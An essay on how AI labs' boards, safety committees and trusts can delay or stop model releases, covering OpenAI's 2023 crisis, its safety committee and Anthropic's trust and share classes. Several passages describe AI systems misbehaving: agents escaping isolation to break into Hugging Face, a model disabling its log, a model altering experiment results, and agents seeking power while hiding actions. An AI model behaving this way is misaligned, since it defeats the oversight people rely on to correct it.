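A committee that requires unanimity can make better decisions if its members have a third voting option. In *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) consider a rule that lets members approve, object or veto, with a proposal passing if a majority approves and nobody vetoes. In their example, three people who share the same aim each have evidence that is right two-thirds of the time. Their decision matches their combined evidence about 88% of the time under plain unanimity and every time with the third option. Under this rule, a lab's reviewer could record a doubt without stopping the release, and save the veto for evidence strong enough to outweigh four clean reports.

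### When a board should overrule a scientist

We have so far assumed that everyone in the group is equally good at judging. But a chief scientist usually understands a model better than a part-time director, and a simple majority vote wastes that knowledge by counting their votes equally. Nitzan and Paroush found the best voting rule for such groups in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). According to the summary in *Ranking of weighted majority rules*, it gives each member's vote a weight equal to the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is that member's chance of being right.

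Suppose the scientist is right 90% of the time and each of five directors 70%, with the two answers equally likely beforehand and the two errors equally bad. The scientist's odds of being right are 9 to 1, and each director's are 7 to 3. Two directors who agree have odds of about 5.4 to 1, and three have about 12.7 to 1, so it takes three to outweigh the scientist. Directors who disagree cancel each other out. A board that splits three to two against the scientist should therefore give way, and one that splits four to one should overrule the scientist. This rule is right 92.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the scientist alone and 83.7% for a majority of the board.

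The rule works only if the directors have evidence of their own. If all five relied on the same management briefing, their votes together count as only one director's and can never outweigh the scientist's. If the scientist wrote the briefing, the directors' agreement adds nothing. To overrule its scientist reasonably, a board therefore needs test results and expert advice from people who do not report to that scientist. It also needs more than a bare majority, unless one of the two possible errors would be much worse than the other.

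A board also has to know how good its scientist is. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) finds that when nobody knows exactly how skill is spread across a panel, following the best expert is far more likely to be the ideal rule than a simple majority. That favours the scientist, provided the board can tell who the best expert is. But someone who is good at building models may not be good at predicting their harms, and there are few past catastrophes to check predictions against. Some people would also deny that a question such as whether to sell to an army has a correct answer. If they are right, the case for a board on such questions depends much more on who has the right to decide than on who is more accurate.

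Incentives change how much weight a scientist's opinion deserves, and the change differs between approvals and objections. A chief scientist who is eager to ship might approve 95% of safe models but also 60% of dangerous ones. Approval would then raise the odds that a model is safe by a factor of only about 1.6. An objection would raise the odds that it is dangerous eightfold, because this scientist rarely objects to a safe model. A board should therefore be much more willing to overrule the scientist's approval than an objection.

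The directors may share an incentive too, particularly if they own stock or owe their seats to the chief executive. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan studies why the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. He argues that a court under outside control produces unanimous verdicts whatever the facts, so a single dissent is a sign that the judges were free of that control.

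The same arithmetic applies to a board under pressure to approve a release. If five directors are each right 70% of the time and vote freely, a four-to-one vote for release multiplies the odds that the system is safe by about 13, and a unanimous vote multiplies them by about 69. But if there is a 10% chance that management controls the whole board, a unanimous vote multiplies them by only about 2.5. Management could hide its control by arranging for one director to dissent. Dewan also notes that the Sanhedrin's junior judges voted first, before they could defer to their seniors, and a board could easily do the same.

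None of these voting models accounts for evidence that gets lost in a summary. Sah and Stiglitz assume that each member passes on only a yes or a no. In the invented Heron case, the directors might read that the AI model switched off its log in 3 trials out of 40. A tester who read the full records might have noticed that all three came just after the model had made an error, which is far more worrying than the count alone. A board that votes on the summary can therefore be wrong even if it is independent and honest. It should be able to read the records and question the tester before it overrules anyone.

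### When a scientist should defy a board

By the same odds, a scientist who is right 90% of the time but disagrees with all five independent directors has only about a 12% chance of being right. Confidence alone therefore doesn't justify defying the board, however good the scientist's record. But if the five directors all relied on one briefing, the scientist's chance of being right is still about 79%.

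A scientist can therefore reasonably defy a board only with a specific reason to discount its vote. The best reason is having evidence the directors have not seen or could not interpret, and the scientist should normally have tried to show it to them first. Another is good evidence that management controlled what the directors saw or how they voted. A scientist who has neither reason is like the estimator Bostrom and colleagues describe, who is one of several and happens to have the most extreme estimate.

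If a scientist and the directors agree that a release carries a 12% chance of catastrophe, but only the scientist thinks that is enough to stop it, they disagree about how much risk to take. The scientist may be right, but scientific expertise gives no special authority on that question.

The kind of defiance matters as well. A scientist who refuses to sign an approval, or asks for two more weeks of tests, usually causes a setback that the lab can recover from. A scientist who releases a model's weights against the board's wishes cannot take them back, and so needs far stronger evidence. Taking a warning outside the company should meet further conditions, because the recipients may be unable to judge it or may spread details that make the danger worse.

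## OpenAI's board and its power to stop a release

In November 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was also a member of its board, so he could vote on the board's decisions rather than only obey or defy them. He and three other directors voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later the board agreed to take Altman back. OpenAI has since given a committee of directors the narrower power to hold back individual models, which the committee has used at least twice.

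In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a fast-growing business. Its directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Of the six directors, Altman, Sutskever and board chair Greg Brockman worked for the company. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Dismissing Altman took a majority, so the independents needed a vote from one of the insiders.

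Much of the first-hand evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. The witnesses testified under oath, but about events more than two years earlier, and the lawyers questioning them wanted to show either that Altman was a liar or that the board was incompetent. In May 2026 the jury found for Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The case was about Musk's claims, so the verdict does not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

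### What the directors knew

Toner testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things" (Lopatto, 2026). She concluded that Altman had little interest in helping the board to oversee him. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview and did not foresee its success, so Altman may not have thought the launch needed the board's attention. But a board cannot stop a launch that it learns about from social media, whatever its legal powers.

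A second complaint concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel, reviewed models before release. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others it did not need one. An expert witness, asked to assume this was true, said a board cannot accept such conduct, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

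The allegation resembles one in a 52-page memo that Sutskever sent to the independent directors before the vote. On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He also wrote that Altman had lied to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about what a senior colleague, Jason Kwon, thought about the Deployment Safety Board. Under questioning in October 2025, Sutskever said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed one. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that he had heard the story from Murati and had never asked Kwon about it. At the time he had thought he knew it was true, and he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

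Most or all of the screenshots in the memo also came from Murati. The independent directors were therefore much like a board relying on one management briefing, except that this briefing was against management. They had some evidence of their own, such as Toner's experience with ChatGPT. Toner testified that no single event had led to the dismissal. The board was reacting to a pattern in Altman's "honesty and candor" and his "resistance of board oversight", according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Murati, the directors' main source, later gave her own account in court and did not disown what she had told them. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern that Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite.

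Altman denied trying to deceive the board and said that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings".

### Four days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman and removed him and Brockman as directors. Brockman then resigned as the company's president. In a short public statement, the board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it, but gave no examples.

Staff and investors turned against the directors over the weekend. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Microsoft, the company's largest backer, offered to hire Altman and other OpenAI staff at a new subsidiary, according to CTech. The offer made the threat much more credible, because signatories could expect to keep earning a salary and continue their research with the same colleagues.

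Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Her reply follows from the nonprofit's purpose, which was to benefit humanity and did not require OpenAI to survive. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, though he was sure these were not such circumstances. But OpenAI's collapse would not have ended its work. Most of the staff would probably have continued it at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board had authority over them.

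The remaining directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Sutskever said he was "not excited" by the idea. By then he was changing sides, and he signed a letter supporting Altman's return and voted to reinstate him. He testified that he did so because he feared the company would otherwise be destroyed.

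Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, yet he spent most of the weekend after the vote off the internet and at first did not know of Microsoft's offer. He testified that he had not worried about losing his equity that weekend, although his share of OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. The board had to decide whether Altman was honest and whether the company could do without him, and Sutskever's scientific expertise was of little use for that. At one point he had supported removing Toner from the board, after she published an article in October 2023 that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI, so the alliance that dismissed Altman was at most a few weeks old.

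D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep a seat after the settlement. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman, whom the old board had dismissed, had a say in who would supervise him next. His conditions for returning had included the old board's departure and a new one vetted with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

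### What the law firm found

The new board set up a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, along with a statement of full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board's public statement accurately described the board's reasons. The directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

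The firm concluded that the decision resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development. If so, the episode did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous model, although people often cite it as an example. But trust in the chief executive is itself a safety matter when part-time directors depend on that person to tell them what the company is about to release. The review is also limited because the directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the settlement that had brought Altman back, and the public has only their summary of it.

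The 2023 board had the power to appoint and dismiss. As the final legal authority, it could also have ordered the company to hold back any model. But it lacked reliable knowledge of what the company was doing and enough support among staff and investors for its decision to last.

### Can a board dismiss a chief executive whom the staff want?

Some people conclude that a lab's board can't really dismiss a popular chief executive. Most of an AI lab's value lies in its researchers and its access to computing power, and both could move to another company within weeks, whereas a mining company that loses its managers still owns the mine. OpenAI's computing power came largely from Microsoft, and in November 2023 both Microsoft and the researchers were ready to follow Altman. On this view, the directors had real legal authority, but over a company that was about to lose its researchers and computing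 power, and the same would happen to any board whose chief executive had the loyalty of the staff and the main investor.

One can reply that the directors lost because they prepared badly and explained their decision even less well. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Before the vote, the directors could have interviewed Kwon and other witnesses themselves, hired outside lawyers, and asked Microsoft what it would do. They could also have given the staff two or three documented examples of what Altman had done. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and a decision nobody had explained to them, so most of those who signed the letter could not tell whether the board had a good case.

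That kind of preparation takes time, though, and the directors thought they needed secrecy. Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he would "find a way to make them disappear". WilmerHale's review took about three months, and an inquiry on that scale could hardly have been kept secret from Altman.

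The board could have avoided this problem by openly suspending Altman while outside lawyers investigated. Staff would probably have accepted a six-week wait for a report more readily than a final dismissal, and Microsoft would have had less reason to make its offer. But people who say the board should have prepared better have to accept that a careful inquiry might not have ended in dismissal. WilmerHale later conducted one and found that Altman's conduct allowed the board to remove him but did not require it to.

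The reply shows that November 2023 does not prove the general claim. The dismissal that failed was hurried, and nobody has yet tried one that was well documented, with a successor ready and the main investor warned. The first argument is still right that pressure from employees and investors discourages a board from acting. OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by May 2026, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so both groups now have far more to lose from upheaval in its leadership. A board would need very good evidence before it risked that, and the model it was worried about might already be released by the time it had gathered the evidence.

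Stopping one release disrupts employees and investors much less than losing a chief executive does. An engineer who would resign over that loss is unlikely to resign because a model comes out in March instead of January, and a big investor can accept the delay too.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. In its first version, the committee could do little to restrain Altman, because he helped write its advice about his own decisions and sat on the board that received it. He was one of four directors on the committee, alongside Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The other members were five of the company's technical and policy experts, including its new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI (2024) described the committee's job as making recommendations to the full board, beginning with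 a 90-day review of the company's safeguards.

In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. A board resolution dated 15 September set out the committee's authority to oversee safety in model development and deployment. The committee is separate from the Safety Advisory Group, the staff body that advises the chief executive on whether a model meets the company's rules.

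State officials became involved in the committee's position when OpenAI wanted to restructure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, and OpenAI needed both of them not to object. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the two offices intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity".

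The most precise statement of the terms is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed in October 2025. Four of them define the committee's position:

- The committee may require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting the release of a model, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.
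- The committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair may not be a director of the company.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors and the committee's members must consider only the mission. They may not consider the financial interests of stockholders or any other interest.

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance profit against public benefit, but the mission-only rule bars OpenAI's directors from doing so on safety issues. A director who voted to release a model because a rival was about to launch would break the company's charter, unless they could show that beating the rival served the mission. That exception could be wide, because a lab that believes it is more careful than its competitors can nearly always argue that its own success is good for humanity.

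Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that under the deal the committee would have a "pretty active role". Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had. Both descriptions are fair, because the agreements mainly made those powers harder to take away. Before October 2025, OpenAI's board could have weakened the committee by a private vote. Now the Foundation must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. However, the memorandum includes no requirement that the attorney general approve such a change.

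The boundaries of "safety and security" also remain unclear. Kolter reads the phrase broadly. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), he said that the committee's concerns ranged from bioweapons and cyberattacks to the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. But OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right, or explained how it interprets the phrase. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and AI policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. If such contracts fall outside the committee's remit, its members could have no authority over which army uses a model, even if they have full authority over how it is tested.

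### What the committee sees, and who sits on it

Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He must receive everything the directors regularly receive, along with any further information they get about AI safety and security. These are generous terms for a supervisor outside the company's board, but they have a weakness that Toner would recognise. If management doesn't tell the directors about a problem, the terms don't entitle Kolter to hear about it either. The committee can ask for more information, and Kolter has testified that it does, but it has to know what to ask about.

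A common way to deal with this is for the committee to hire its own staff, who talk to the company's engineers every day. In November 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if Kolter's group could hire staff. Ten months later, Calvin and four others wrote Not For Private Gain's assessment, which found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and most of those it announced were to work on its charitable grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and he called the Foundation a grantmaking organisation.

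It is hard to blame only the company for this. Under the memorandum, the company must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about how much is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. If the Foundation wanted ten engineers to examine test results for Kolter, it could apparently insist on them.

The Foundation may not insist because its board is nearly the same as the company's. At the start of September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all except Kolter, were also directors of the company. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, joined both boards in July and run companies that are OpenAI customers. The Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and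 can also remove them, but nine of its ten directors would be deciding on their own removal.

Some overlap between the boards is useful, since a director who attends the company's meetings knows more than one who does not. Directors who sit on both boards must still consider only the mission when they decide on safety. But a director who has just approved a sales forecast in one meeting will still remember it in the next, and will find it awkward to delay the product.

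### Two delays and one escape

For more than a year after the committee was formed, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it had ever used its power. In the autumn of 2025, Kolter declined to say, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. On 12 May 2026, he testified that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and that its requests for more data before a final review had caused other delays. He said the committee had met no pushback.

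Kolter's testimony that the committee has delayed models is the best evidence so far that a board committee can slow a leading lab. The committee did so without a staff revolt or an investor campaign, which supports the idea that a limited power is easier to use than dismissal. But the public does not know which models were delayed, for how long, or what concerned the committee. The testimony is consistent with either a week's wait for a missing test or a two-month hold on a flagship model. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays that matter little to the company.

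The summer of 2026 was a harder test. The models that broke into Hugging Face had been misbehaving for weeks before the attack, according to a timeline that Not For Private Gain assembled from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation, but advised that stopping it was not required. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The company realised that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

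At each of these points, someone at OpenAI made a safety decision that might have gone differently if a more cautious person had been asked. It is not publicly known whether the committee heard about the warning signs. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

Even a fully informed committee could not have prevented the break-in by halting a release, because nobody had proposed one. The committee also has authority over model development, and its approval right might cover a decision to restart an evaluation. But a part-time committee that meets to review finished models is badly placed to make that decision over a holiday weekend. It would need a rule that certain events, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to the internet, automatically stop testing until the committee has reviewed them.

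OpenAI released Astra in early September, after designating it Critical for cyberattack. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reported that the committee has the final say on such releases and that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents. The committee may have questioned the company closely about Astra and been satisfied by the new safeguards, or it may have approved the model after a short briefing. OpenAI's published safety framework does not help settle which happened, because it dates from April 2025 and does not mention the committee's power, confirmed six months later, to halt a release that the thresholds would allow.

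### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He also helped develop the method of training models on human feedback that most chatbots now use. He has since founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He kept his government post, but the Foundation said he would recuse himself in that role from model evaluations and from anything to do with OpenAI.

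Christiano attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. He and Kolter are now the two Foundation directors who are not also directors of the company. The agreements with both states required a second such director by late October 2026, and OpenAI met that deadline several weeks early. If the committee's other three members are the same as in 2025, all three sit on both boards, and Kolter and Christiano would need to persuade one of them to win a majority vote.

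Christiano is valuable to the committee mainly because he has trained models and studied how they might deceive their testers, so he can read an evaluation report and notice which test is missing. He also disagrees openly with the industry's usual view of its own progress. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" of AI in the very near term. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, while stressing that these were subjective estimates and not the output of a model. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

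He argued that AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research, so that each generation speeds up the next, perhaps too fast for anyone to check the results. He also argued that labs train their agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done when that earns more reward. He thought recent incidents had shown that this second danger was more than theoretical. He listed slowing development as one step a lab could take without waiting for its rivals, but he believed that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require countries to coordinate.

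Companies rarely appoint a supervisor who says publicly that the company is not on course to be safe. OpenAI can reasonably present this as a sign that it wants to hear criticism. A sceptic would say that the appointment also lends the company Christiano's reputation, and that a critic who joins a confidential committee may have to keep quiet about what he learns. Christiano seems to have foreseen the second point. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

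By that standard the committee has little to show so far. It is known to have delayed releases twice, but it has not named the models or given its reasons, and the delays became public only because a lawyer asked about them in court. OpenAI could disclose more without giving away secrets. The California agreement already requires the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. That report could list each release the committee delayed, how long the delay lasted and what the company changed before release.

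## Who chooses the board: trusts, founders and parent companies

A director who votes to hold back a model may have to answer to whoever appointed them. If the chief executive controls appointments, the director can lose the seat over that vote, and the replacement will probably be more agreeable. OpenAI's nonprofit parent appoints the company's directors, although nearly all of the parent's own directors also sit on the company's board. At Anthropic, a trust whose members hold no stock in the company appoints most of the directors. Google DeepMind answers to Alphabet's management, and Meta's chief executive has enough votes to elect every director himself.

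### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders set it up in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a status that gives the public no say in who the directors are. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company did not think this status was enough. In 2023 the company created a trust with five trustees and gave them a special class of stock, Class T, to elect and remove directors. The trust started with one board seat out of five and was to gain a majority in stages, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It now has the right to elect four of the seven directors.

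The trustees may not own Anthropic stock. Their Class T share pays them nothing and they cannot sell it, so they do not profit from a release or lose money from a delay. Few other supervisors of a lab have so little financial stake in its decisions.

Anthropic picked the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees now vote on who serves next, in consultation with Anthropic. In October 2026 the trust had four members and an empty seat, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on security.

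These are good people to ask about a director's character, or about a contract with an army. But none of the four made a career of studying how AI systems go wrong. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of the first five trustees and did have that background. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees could make up for this by electing directors who can read a test report. So far they have mostly chosen experienced executives. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

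### The founders' share

Anthropic filed for an initial public offering on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November, after it raised a record $81.3 billion. Its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), divides the company's stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Most matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
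| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company they own | Most matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | No |

Class F is a single share whose votes decide nearly everything stockholders vote on, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Seven founders control it, including chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president and board chair. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. Investors therefore gain control when the founders are divided, which could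 well happen when a safety decision is hardest.

The founders' share of the votes far exceeds their share of the equity. Each holds roughly 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and together the seven own about a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing their 50.1% of the votes. Each would still keep about $4 billion in Anthropic stock at that price, so the founders would still have a larger financial interest in the company than the trustees.

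The founders also gained some influence over the trust's appointments. The trust elects three directors by itself and nominates a fourth, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove the fourth, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The founders will probably control that committee, and Daniela Amodei sits on it. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, said in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) that these changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally altering how the company is governed. He may be understating their effect, because the trust needs the fourth director to have a majority on the seven-member board.

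Stockholders may also be able to change the trust itself. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish it, under terms that Anthropic had not published. In June 2026, before the founders' share existed, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported a similar criticism from Fried and a co-author. The IPO seems to have moved this power away from outside investors. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees would presumably do so through their Class E shares, which carry votes only on specified matters.

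### When the trustees want to withhold a model

In a hypothetical case, Anthropic has a model that would bring in $1 billion a month. In 4 out of 200 long research tasks, the model altered the results of an experiment to make its own proposal look better. The trustees want to delay its release for four months while researchers find out why. The chief executive thinks monitoring will catch the behaviour and wants to release it now.

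The trustees may hear about the 4 tasks only after the chief executive has approved the risk assessment. They can ask for an outside review and advise a delay, but the chief executive can still keep the launch date. Anthropic states in the prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

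The trustees then go to the directors they elected. They can show these directors the test results and ask for a vote, but they can't give them orders, because a director has to use their own judgement about what the company owes its stockholders and the public. The board can order the delay if four of its seven members agree. The chief executive, the president and the third director elected through the founders' share would probably vote to release, so the trustees need all four of their own directors.

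If all four vote for delay, the model stays inside the company. They could also dismiss a chief executive who ignored them. The founders could not use their 50.1% stake to reverse the order, because stockholders elect directors but do not manage the company, and the founders' stake does not elect the trust's directors. The founders could, however, use it to keep a dismissed chief executive on the board as an ordinary director.

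Now suppose that one of the four directors sides with the chief executive, and the board votes four to three for release. If the trust elected that director by itself, the trustees can remove them and appoint someone who takes the four tasks more seriously. If the director needed the nominating committee's consent, the founders' allies on the committee can refuse to let the trustees remove them, which leaves the trust with three votes. The outcome of a close dispute therefore depends on a director whom both the trustees and the founders' committee found acceptable. That director might be quite independent, but the trustees cannot count on their vote.

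Replacing a director also takes time. One of the trust's seats fell vacant in May 2026, when Jay Kreps, a technology executive, resigned. It was still empty in early October, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). For about five months, the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board but had elected only three of its six sitting directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could normally break a tied vote, and so would have won any dispute in which the board split along those lines. In the invented case, the model could be on sale long before the trustees found a new director.

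If the trustees win the vote, the founders can try to overrule the trust with the employees' help. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff have a formal vote on some matters, so they might not need to threaten anything. They could also stop the founders from overruling the trust by refusing to join them, and some staff have called for the company to train new models more slowly. To overrule the trustees, a chief executive would have to persuade at least three other founders, and then colleagues who may have read the same test results.

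The trustees' power to appoint directors is therefore a poor way to win a dispute a week before a launch. It will probably do more good if they use it years earlier to choose directors who will insist on seeing the evidence and are willing to vote against the chief executive.

### Alphabet and Meta

The same dispute would end much sooner at Google DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. If Kavukcuoglu wanted to withhold a profitable model and Pichai disagreed, Pichai could order its release. Alphabet's board could overrule or dismiss Pichai, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, so they can replace the board. The independent board that DeepMind's founders once proposed would have put three outsiders into this chain of command. Without it, nobody in the chain has the specific job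 of protecting the public from DeepMind's models.

A rich parent company can still be good for safety. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so it can afford to delay an AI model more easily than a company that sells little besides AI. That decision would be up to Pichai and, above him, Page and Brin.

Meta's directors have even less independence, because Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chair. Benzinga puts his share of the votes at about 60%, although he owns less than 15% of the company's stock. The directors could legally order him to withhold a model, but they know he could replace all of them at the next election.

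Outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta can still put proposals to the annual meeting, though these are usually requests that don't bind the board even if they pass. In 2024 shareholders at both companies voted on requests for a report on the risk of misinformation from generative AI, and neither passed. The founders' votes make the results easy to misread. If Zuckerberg casts 60% of the votes against a proposal, it can't get more than 40%, so a proposal that gets 20% has won half of the other votes. At Anthropic, a united group of founders can defeat any such proposal with 50.1% of the votes.

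### Should investors have less power?

The main argument for insulating supervisors from investors is that investors collect the profits from a release but bear little of the harm it does to others. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave an example in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, they would have had a duty to sell to him because he offered far more than their advisers believed the company was worth. Anthropic's directors could refuse such an offer, and outside investors could not vote them out for it.

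Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told The Irish Times that the company would act "in favour of safety rather than in favour of making money". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that, on the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to train and release AI systems, and said the company would not "bend to either business or political pressure". The founders' share prevents investors from replacing Amodei, which makes his promise easier to keep but also means they can't remove him if he breaks it.

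Investors don't need votes to put pressure on a company. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026). Almost $70 billion of that is due within a year. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could easily survive the $4 billion delay in the invented case. A year without a new model would be much more serious. Employees also own shares, so a fall in the price would hurt people whose votes could help the founders overrule the trust.

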